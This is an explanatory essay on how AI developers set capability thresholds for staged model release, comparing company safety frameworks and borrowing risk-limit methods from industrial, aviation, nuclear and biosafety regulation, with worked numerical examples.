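# Setting capability thresholds for the staged release of AI models

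## What a capability threshold decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer must add protections, limit who can use the model, or hold it back. Most leading AI companies now publish such thresholds, usually for helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. The thresholds appear in a safety framework, a policy that also covers how the company will test for those abilities and respond to them.

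The promise is conditional. In 2023 developers could not know what their models would do in 2026, but they could say in advance how they would respond if a model could, for example, guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, says that without a level fixed beforehand, safety decisions become ad hoc and a company struggles to weigh risks against benefits.

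### One model, and the terms for it

A model that is very good at writing and debugging software may also help attackers break into computer systems, since whoever finds a security hole can either patch it or exploit it.

The developer might set its capability threshold at the point where the model can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working code to exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists a similar condition as one of two for "Critical" cyber ability, the higher of two levels in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The other condition is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Under the framework, a model at the lower level, "High", needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to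 release it.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm rather than the model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) outlines one under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

Uplift is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing the harmful task, compared with not having it. In an invented example, 2 in 100 amateur attackers can get into a hospital's network with ordinary tools, and 10 in 100 can with the model's help, so the uplift is 8 percentage points. The result depends on which tools count as ordinary. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its High level with the tools available in 2021, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),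 a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. On that baseline, uplift does not shrink because other chatbots have come out since. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. If a competitor's model already gets 9 in 100 attackers into the hospital's network, the new one adds only 1 percentage point.

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model of a given ability. The developer can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), restrict who gets access, and monitor use. It can also guard the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model outside the developer's controls. Some attackers will still get through, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk. In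 the invented case, if 3 in 100 attackers still succeed, one of the three succeeds because of the model.

A threshold helps only if the developer knows what the model can do. Tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, a process called elicitation. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Without such techniques, a model can look weaker than it will be when used by a patient attacker. A careful developer therefore leaves a safety margin by acting when test results are still somewhat below the level it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, applies protections before a model reaches the critical levels the company has set.

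A developer can also deploy a model in stages, giving it to successively wider groups (security firms it has vetted, then paying customers, then everyone) and making a new decision before each step.

### The decision and its two errors

At some point the developer has to treat the model as either past the threshold or below it, whatever the evidence looks like. Either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

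| | Developer treats the model as past the threshold | Developer treats the model as below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is past it** | Correct: strong safeguards go on a model that needs them | **Miss:** attackers get a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards |
| **Model is below it** | **False alarm:** users bear delays and refusals that the model's ability does not justify | Correct: the model goes out with ordinary safeguards |

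The model's actual ability determines the row, so the developer chooses only the column, based on test results that may be misleading.

A false alarm does more harm than it may seem to. Before releasing its first model at the Critical level, OpenAI warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. A false alarm causes the same disruption as a correct classification but provides much less protection, and it hinders defenders who would have used the model to find and patch vulnerabilities. A miss is worse once somebody uses the model for an attack, but it can go unnoticed for a long time before that.

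In practice, developers often cannot tell which cell they are in. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model, and more tests over the following weeks showed that the model was past the threshold. The evidence in biology has been less clear. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and nobody has the evidence to tell whether that was a false alarm.

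A miss may also have happened already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If they had, and Anthropic was treating them as below it, that was a miss by the definition above even though no catastrophe was near, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed well before the danger arrives.

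The table takes the threshold as given, but a developer can read every test correctly and still go wrong because it set the threshold in the wrong place. It may lock down models that would have done no harm because the threshold is too strict, or release dangerous models it believes are safe because the threshold is too loose. Strictness can even cause misses. Under Anthropic's older policy, crossing the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or a pause in development, which gave the company a reason not to declare them crossed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

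### Why developers measure ability

The public cares about harm, but a model's ability alone doesn't cause it. A break-in at a hospital also requires an attacker who wants to do it, access to the model, and failures in both the model's safeguards and the hospital's defences. Developers set their thresholds on ability mainly because it is the closest thing to harm that they can test before release. They could use at least three other things instead. The examples here for capability, risk and outcome are illustrations, not any company's wording.

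| Kind of threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Easy to count, and to forecast before training starts | Lets through small models with dangerous skills and catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems unaided | Testers can check it on the model itself | Leaves out who will use the model, and under what protections |
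| Risk | The yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack rises by at most 0.1 percentage points | Limits the harm directly | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |
| Outcome | The model would uniquely enable an attacker to shut down a power grid | Ties testing to a concrete disaster | Depends on guessing the right scenarios |

The compute figure comes from the EU's AI Act, which classifies general-purpose models above it as having "systemic risk" and puts heavier duties on their providers. Compute has tracked ability fairly well so far, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The Frontier Model Forum would use compute at most as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

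Risk thresholds are the best option in principle. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack both. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company that must keep its estimated risk under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They advise companies to first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help choose the capability level that should trigger safeguards, then rely mainly on that level in day-to-day decisions. That seems right for now, though the capability threshold is only as good as the reasoning that links it to the risk.

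Outcome thresholds are the newest of the four. In its February 2025 framework, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, lists scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. On a plain reading of "uniquely", a model would pass, however capable it was, if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, so the threshold would loosen as the field advanced.

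Ability is easier to measure than risk, but still hard to measure. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects researchers' complaints that the published levels are too loosely worded to work as triggers. One example is "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Anthropic, itself a developer, similarly found pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

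### How the frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. The framework described near-term levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. Anthropic hoped to define those once it better understood what such models would be like. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They remained free to define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Four more companies joined later, and seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments, as Pistillo notes.

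By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set capability thresholds. All twelve describe protections for released models, but only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no published framework at the time of writing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

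Lawmakers have since adopted this approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second framework explaining how its practices align with both.

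In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level, with the added protections described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic had stopped promising fixed safeguards for its more distant levels in February, though it kept the safeguards already in place. By the end of November it had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

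A developer that wants to set a threshold well has to start by deciding how much risk is tolerable, and it can borrow methods for this from safety engineers in older industries. It then translates that limit into a level of ability. Next, it weighs the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss to decide how cautious to be. It can sensibly measure the model and decide how much margin to leave only after it has done this. It then releases the model in stages. If it learns from experience that the threshold was too strict or too loose, it has to move the threshold without weakening the commitment behind it, while competitors who promised less continue to release models.

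## Choosing a tolerable level of risk: methods from safety engineering

Engineers cannot make a chemical plant, an airliner or a reactor perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have set this level in three ways: by looking at risks people already run (such as driving), by weighing costs against benefits, or by copying another industry's figure, as most appear to have done.

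British factories use a numerical limit on tolerable risk mostly as a backstop, aircraft designers base much of their analysis on one, and microbiology laboratories don't use one.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase whose meaning comes from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out the court's test. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Risk specialists call a risk that passes this test ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable".

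On its own, the test would let an employer run an enormous risk if reducing it were expensive enough. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore adds an upper and a lower limit, both expressed as one person's chance of death in a year.

| Region | Yearly chance of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
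| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep existing controls working, and add others only where they are reasonably practicable |

Most disputes concern the middle region. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals and has since been withdrawn, gave rough figures for how much operators should spend to reduce risks there. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became grossly disproportionate. If a new valve would prevent one expected death over a plant's life, an operator near the upper limit might have to install it even at £16.5 million, while one near the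 floor could refuse at not much more than £1.65 million. The evidence needed also increases with the risk, from a qualitative argument for small risks to a full numerical risk assessment for those close to the limit.

HSE set the boundaries by judgement, after long dealings with employers, workers and the public, and calls them guidelines. It admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, roughly one-twentieth of the limit. Most of the protection comes from good practice, meaning controls that the law, regulators or industry bodies already recognise. HSE expects operators to adopt these controls regardless of their risk estimates. AI developers have much less established practice to follow, so they would depend more on a numerical limit than a British factory does.

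The rule also has critics, mainly in nuclear power, who object to the word "reasonably". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government set up, reported that the way companies and regulators interpret it fosters risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The government is taking forward all the recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. But Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the government's clarification of risk definitions was over 90 days late by late September 2026.

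The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping its own version of the rule, "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping its maximum radiation doses (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, said the idea behind the rule was fair but that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter protection (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). HSE, by contrast, does not intend to change the principles of its own framework.

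An AI developer could fall into the same pattern if its policy required it to keep reducing risk but didn't specify when to stop. The policy needs a lower risk threshold, below which no further reduction is required, as well as an upper one.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a standard for electronic safety equipment, such as the automatic shut-off that keeps a fuel tank from overflowing. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure probabilities. The measure is the chance of failure when needed for equipment that rarely has to act, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for equipment in constant use.

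| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These bands describe how reliable the equipment is, but the standard does not set how much risk is tolerable. The operator takes that limit from a regulator or its own policy, then calculates how reliable the equipment must be. Suppose that without a shut-off, a tank would overflow and cause a deadly fire once every 10 years, and the operator will tolerate one such fire every 50,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times the tank needs it, which falls in SIL 3.

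To show that hardware meets its level, engineers combine failure records for each component with the layout of the system and the interval between tests. Software does not wear out and its faults are design mistakes, so the standard instead prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at each level. At SIL 4, the assessors must come from an independent organisation. A shut-off that narrowly misses SIL 3 counts as SIL 2, and the operator must improve it, add another layer of protection, or alter the plant so that it depends less on the shut-off.

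An AI developer would most like to borrow safety engineering's method of calculating backwards from a tolerable level of risk. If the developer knew how many people would try to misuse a model and how much harm each success would do, it could work out how often its classifiers may fail.

### Severity and failure rate in aviation

Aviation regulators allow a failure less often the worse its consequences. Under current American and European guidance, a failure that greatly increases the crew's workload should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill a few people on board, and about once in a billion hours for one that could destroy the aircraft.

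Regulators derived the last figure from a historical record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one accident per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed, without much evidence, that around 100 different system failures could destroy a large aircraft, and divided the target equally among them.

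The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas each AI company sets its own thresholds. The manufacturer must show the agency that its design complies, using component records, tests, and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back through every combination of failures that could produce it. If a failure is too frequent for its class, the designers can make it rarer or make its effects milder, for example by adding a backup instrument.

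Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. This rule protects passengers when the probability estimates are wrong.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill thousands. If a plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death, each neighbour's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, whether the plant would kill them one at a time or all together. Regulators who care about the difference use an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. They set a limit on that frequency that falls as N rises.

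HSE fixes one point on its curve by specifying that an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk they posed to local residents, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

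The slope of the curve is a separate choice. In its chemical-site guidance, HSE assumed that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear regulator is especially averse to large accidents, so it requires one with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. The table extends both lines to show how much the slope matters, though its last row goes far beyond anything either regulator had in mind.

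| Deaths in one accident | British line, yearly limit | Dutch line, yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |

At a million deaths, the two lines differ by a factor of 10 million, and no evidence could show that an activity meets the Dutch one. Regulators also disagree about smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI company copying another industry's limit for catastrophes could therefore find support for almost any number.

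Analysts place a site on the curve by listing its possible accidents, estimating how often each would happen and modelling how many people each would kill. HSE's chemical-site guidance put a second line a hundred times below the upper one, with ALARP applying in between. But HSE's policy at the time was to encourage improvements there, not force them, when the only concern was how many people might die in a single accident.

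### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. In the United States, guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health defines these levels. Level 1 covers microbes not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 2 covers common causes of disease, such as salmonella, and level 3 covers serious infections that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis. Level 4 covers infections that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus disease.

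Each biosafety level is a list of working practices, equipment and building features, with no failure probability attached. The requirements run from handwashing at level 1 to air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets at level 4. Inspectors can check that the features are present and working. The institution decides which level an experiment needs, and the same microbe can need different levels for different work. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the CDC advised that laboratories could do routine diagnostic testing at level 2 but should grow the virus only at level 3.

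Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on this system in 2023. At first an ASL described both how dangerous a model was and how the company should protect it, whereas microbiologists classify microbes and laboratories separately. Anthropic later redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards, separate from the capability thresholds that trigger them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer severely criticise the company's policy in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, but they call this "a useful and important distinction".

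The biosafety-level system suits a field that cannot calculate its risks, which is presumably why it appealed to an AI company. It works in biology partly because microbiologists have usually studied a microbe and the infections it causes for years before they assign it a level, whereas an AI developer has to classify a new model within weeks. Because the levels don't specify a probability of escape, a laboratory can meet every requirement without anyone having stated how likely an escape is or what likelihood would be acceptable.

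### What carries over to AI

The numerical methods all depend on failure records, which AI developers lack. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover its abilities afterwards. Nobody can break a model into parts with known failure rates and add up those rates.

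Testing the whole system helps less than it seems to, because the results apply only to attacks that resemble the ones in the test, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. If a safeguard holds in every one of *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate against attacks like those tested is below about 3/*n*. A developer could easily run 3,000 trials, and if the safeguard held in all of them, they would support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 such attacks.

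A valve that fails once in 1,000 uses does so regardless of anyone's intentions, but somebody attacking a classifier with the same failure rate can try 1,000 different prompts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 63%, and the attacker can then reuse and share that prompt. Collman and colleagues argue that a defence covering 99% of the possible ways in can stop only 1% of attacks. That is an extreme case, because a developer can also ban accounts and fix holes as it finds them. Still, a failure rate from random testing can be far too optimistic to use in a SIL calculation. To protect against sabotage, nuclear regulators instead specify the attackers' skills, weapons and inside help, and require the plant's guards to be able to defeat them. An AI developer could state its assumptions about attackers in the same way.

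Developers can also overestimate how much protection several safeguards provide together. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each let through 1 attack in 100. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if 5% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a rare language missing from the training data for both, about 6 attacks in 10,000 get through. IEC 61508 includes a correction for shared causes, which hardware engineers can draw on experience to estimate. AI developers have little evidence on which to base an estimate, and a determined attacker will search for such shared weaknesses.

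AI models also have more varied uses than airliners. The same model may help with homework, drug design and malware. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the scope of a risk threshold, perhaps to large-scale harm from single events where no company further down the chain could be held responsible. The size of the limit depends on what it covers. American regulators used to limit each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer that applies one limit separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control accepts up to three times that much risk in total. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed method for adding up such different risks, or for deciding whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

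Finally, the evidence goes out of date quickly. An airline flies the design that the regulator certified, and a major change to it requires new analysis. Lee and colleagues note that a company building on another firm's AI model may not know that the model has changed. Further training or better tools can also give an existing model abilities it did not have when its developer tested it.

Some older safety practices remain usable despite these problems because they don't require a failure rate. A developer can insist, as aviation regulators do, that no single safeguard's failure should be enough to allow a catastrophe. It can also answer the two questions HSE wanted chemical plants to answer: what more could we do to reduce the risk, and why have we not done it?

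### The argument over stating a risk limit

Most developers have set capability thresholds without first putting a number on the risk they will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to choose a number first, despite these difficulties. Companies that set capability thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster and neglected how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society's defences are good. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons and put its effort where it does the most good. A company that has set its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, after seeing a worrying estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

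The main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to use. The evidence is thin, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. If experts' estimates of how much a model adds to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, they will disagree about whether it exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000. A company could then get the answer it wants by choosing which experts to ask. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one might judge how much the model helps with planning, another with obtaining the pathogen, and others with producing and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one of them to manipulate the overall estimate, though it does not make the individual guesses more accurate.

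Koessler and colleagues compromise by letting the risk threshold inform the capability threshold without dictating it. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use broad safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements. A company can also compare its risk estimate with the limit before each release. An estimate above the limit might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically block the release. Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, if the benefits are large or it has good reason to distrust the estimates. That seems sensible while the estimates are this poor, but it also gives companies an easy excuse for keeping loose thresholds. Outsiders could judge whether a company had good reason to set its estimate aside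 only if it published both the estimate and its reasons.

Collman and colleagues think developers have used uncertainty as an excuse not to estimate risk. They reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding should lead to a high and uncertain risk estimate, and that leaving the risk out implies it is small. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

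The three wrote the piece for a series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest figures to count against continuing at all. Their complaint about missing numbers does not depend on that belief, but it is based partly on documents that have since changed. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and in the one METR reviewed, it judged catastrophic risk to be low. That is more than the old frameworks offered, but the rating is still verbal, not numerical, and Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely set their limits in words alone.

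Both sides seem partly right. An estimate that spans three orders of magnitude is too imprecise to determine whether a model should be released, but it can show the public how much risk a company is prepared to accept. Developers could publish such estimates well before the estimates are good enough to base release decisions on.

In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues still list how to define acceptable risk for AI in a way that connects to actual harm as an open question, and they offer no solution. They also warn about marginal risk, which developers measure against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Some European transport regulators also use a comparative rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. In AI the baseline keeps moving, so the total risk can climb even when each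 release adds only a little. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies at least state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

They also argue that regulators should ideally set the limit, because the public bears the harm and companies have a stake in where it is set. California's Senate Bill 53 sets only the severity part of such a limit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It gives no maximum yearly probability, so developers still have to choose one themselves.

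## Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

A developer that has chosen a risk limit cannot test a model against it directly, because no test measures the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The developer has to work out which model ability would push the risk over the limit, and describe that ability clearly enough for testers to recognise it. It does this by naming the harm, describing who would cause it and roughly how, finding the obstacle that stops most of those people today, and stating the ability that would remove that obstacle.

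### From a harm to an ability

The choice of harm affects the threshold because causing a smaller disaster usually takes less capability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer that started from the 50 casualties in California's law would probably set lower thresholds.

OpenAI also decides at this stage which dangers get a threshold. The AI ability must have a believable route to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure that ability. The harm must also be out of reach without advanced AI, and must either happen at once or have no workable remedy. Help with nuclear and radiological weapons does not currently meet all of these conditions, so OpenAI studies it without setting a threshold.

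Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that follows the remaining steps closely. The harm is an event at least as bad as Covid-19. The team that might cause it has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and would have to take a weapon from design to use. Anthropic thinks the team's main obstacle is expertise, since it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model therefore crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that specialist.

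The threshold therefore has to be based on the right obstacle. If most teams fail because of equipment or practical laboratory skill, a model could replace the specialist without adding much risk, and the threshold would be too strict. If a model let a team do without specialist-level knowledge, for example by coordinating many ordinary scientists, it could raise the risk while staying below the threshold as worded.

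### An invented example

Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe. It believes that groups make 200 attempts a year to cause it, and that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success without the model. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that at least one attempt succeeds without the model is then about 1 in 5,000 a year.

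If the model multiplies each attempt's chance of success by *k*, the combined chance rises from 200 in a million to *k* × 200 in a million, so the model adds (*k* − 1) × 200 in a million. The developer's limit on added risk is 1,000 in a million, which the model reaches when *k* is 6, making each attempt six times as likely to succeed.

Now suppose safeguards deny the model's help to 90% of attempts. Only 20 attempts a year benefit, so the model adds (*k* − 1) × 20 in a million and reaches the limit at 51-fold. If there are no safeguards and 2,000 attempts a year, it reaches the limit at only 1.5-fold. In general,

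*k* = 1 + *L* / (*N* × *p* × *h*)

where *L* is the limit, *N* the number of attempts a year, *p* the unaided chance of success, and *h* the share of attempts that get the model's help.

| Assumptions | Attempts that get help | Limit reached at |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts, no safeguards | 200 | 6-fold |
| 200 attempts, safeguards deny help to 90% | 20 | 51-fold |
| 2,000 attempts, no safeguards | 2,000 | 1.5-fold |
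| 200 attempts, plus 200 more that the model's help encourages, no safeguards | 400 | 3-fold |

The last row needs a slightly different calculation because the extra attempts would not have happened without the model, so all of their risk counts as added. The developer tolerates the same risk in every row. The threshold ranges from 1.5-fold to 51-fold only because the developer's guesses about attackers and safeguards change, and an AI company is poorly placed to make the guesses about attackers.

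It is risky to set a threshold that relies on safeguards. A model that multiplies a group's chance of success by 20 is comfortably within the limit while the safeguards hold. If thieves copied its weights and shared them with all 200 groups, it would add 3,800 in a million to the risk, nearly four times the limit. The developer can instead set the threshold at a sixfold increase, calculated without safeguards, and require safeguards once a model reaches it. The developer can then use the same calculation to work out how effective the safeguards must be. For an 11-fold model they must deny help to half of all attempts, and for a 51-fold model to 90%.

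No trial could detect a rise from 1 in a million to 6 in a million, so the developer has to measure how often people get past the obstacle it identified earlier. Suppose only 1 attempt in 100 gets past that obstacle, and 1 in 10,000 of those goes on to succeed. If the model helps with nothing else, a sixfold rise overall means that 6 attempts in 100 now get past. Testers can check for this by having volunteers try a harmless version of the task, some with the model and some without. They would need roughly 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 6%. A developer that expects 2,000 attempts a year would need to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, which takes nearly 8,000 people in each group, so it may be unable to measure its own threshold.

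The unaided chance of success is especially hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare. A developer can avoid estimating it by stating the threshold as an added chance of success rather than a multiple of the unaided one. In the basic case, the model reaches the limit when it adds 5 successes per million attempts, whatever the chance was before. To turn those 5 successes into a test score, the developer still has to estimate how often groups succeed once they are past the obstacle.

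### How developers word their thresholds

Published thresholds describe the attackers and the ability in words and are not derived from a calculation like this one. They can be usefully compared by who gets help, what the help lets them do, and what baseline it is measured against. The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026.

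| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and use a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
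| Anthropic, automated research | Anthropic itself | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Progress without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, High cyber | Not stated | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Anyone able to direct the model | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | Not stated |
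| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | Set scenarios |

A good threshold would also lead two competent assessors with the same evidence to the same answer. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons probably would not, because the definition does not specify how much help is significant. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic training. If a trial found that a model raised amateurs' success rate from 2% to 5%, one assessor could call that a small gain of 3 percentage points, and another could point out that it more than doubled their chances.

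The novel-weapons threshold is much more specific, with a budget, a type of team and a dated baseline. But nobody can assemble such a team, limit it to the AI models of 2023 and watch it try to build a weapon, so assessors must rely on expert opinion about what a hypothetical team could do, and experts may disagree.

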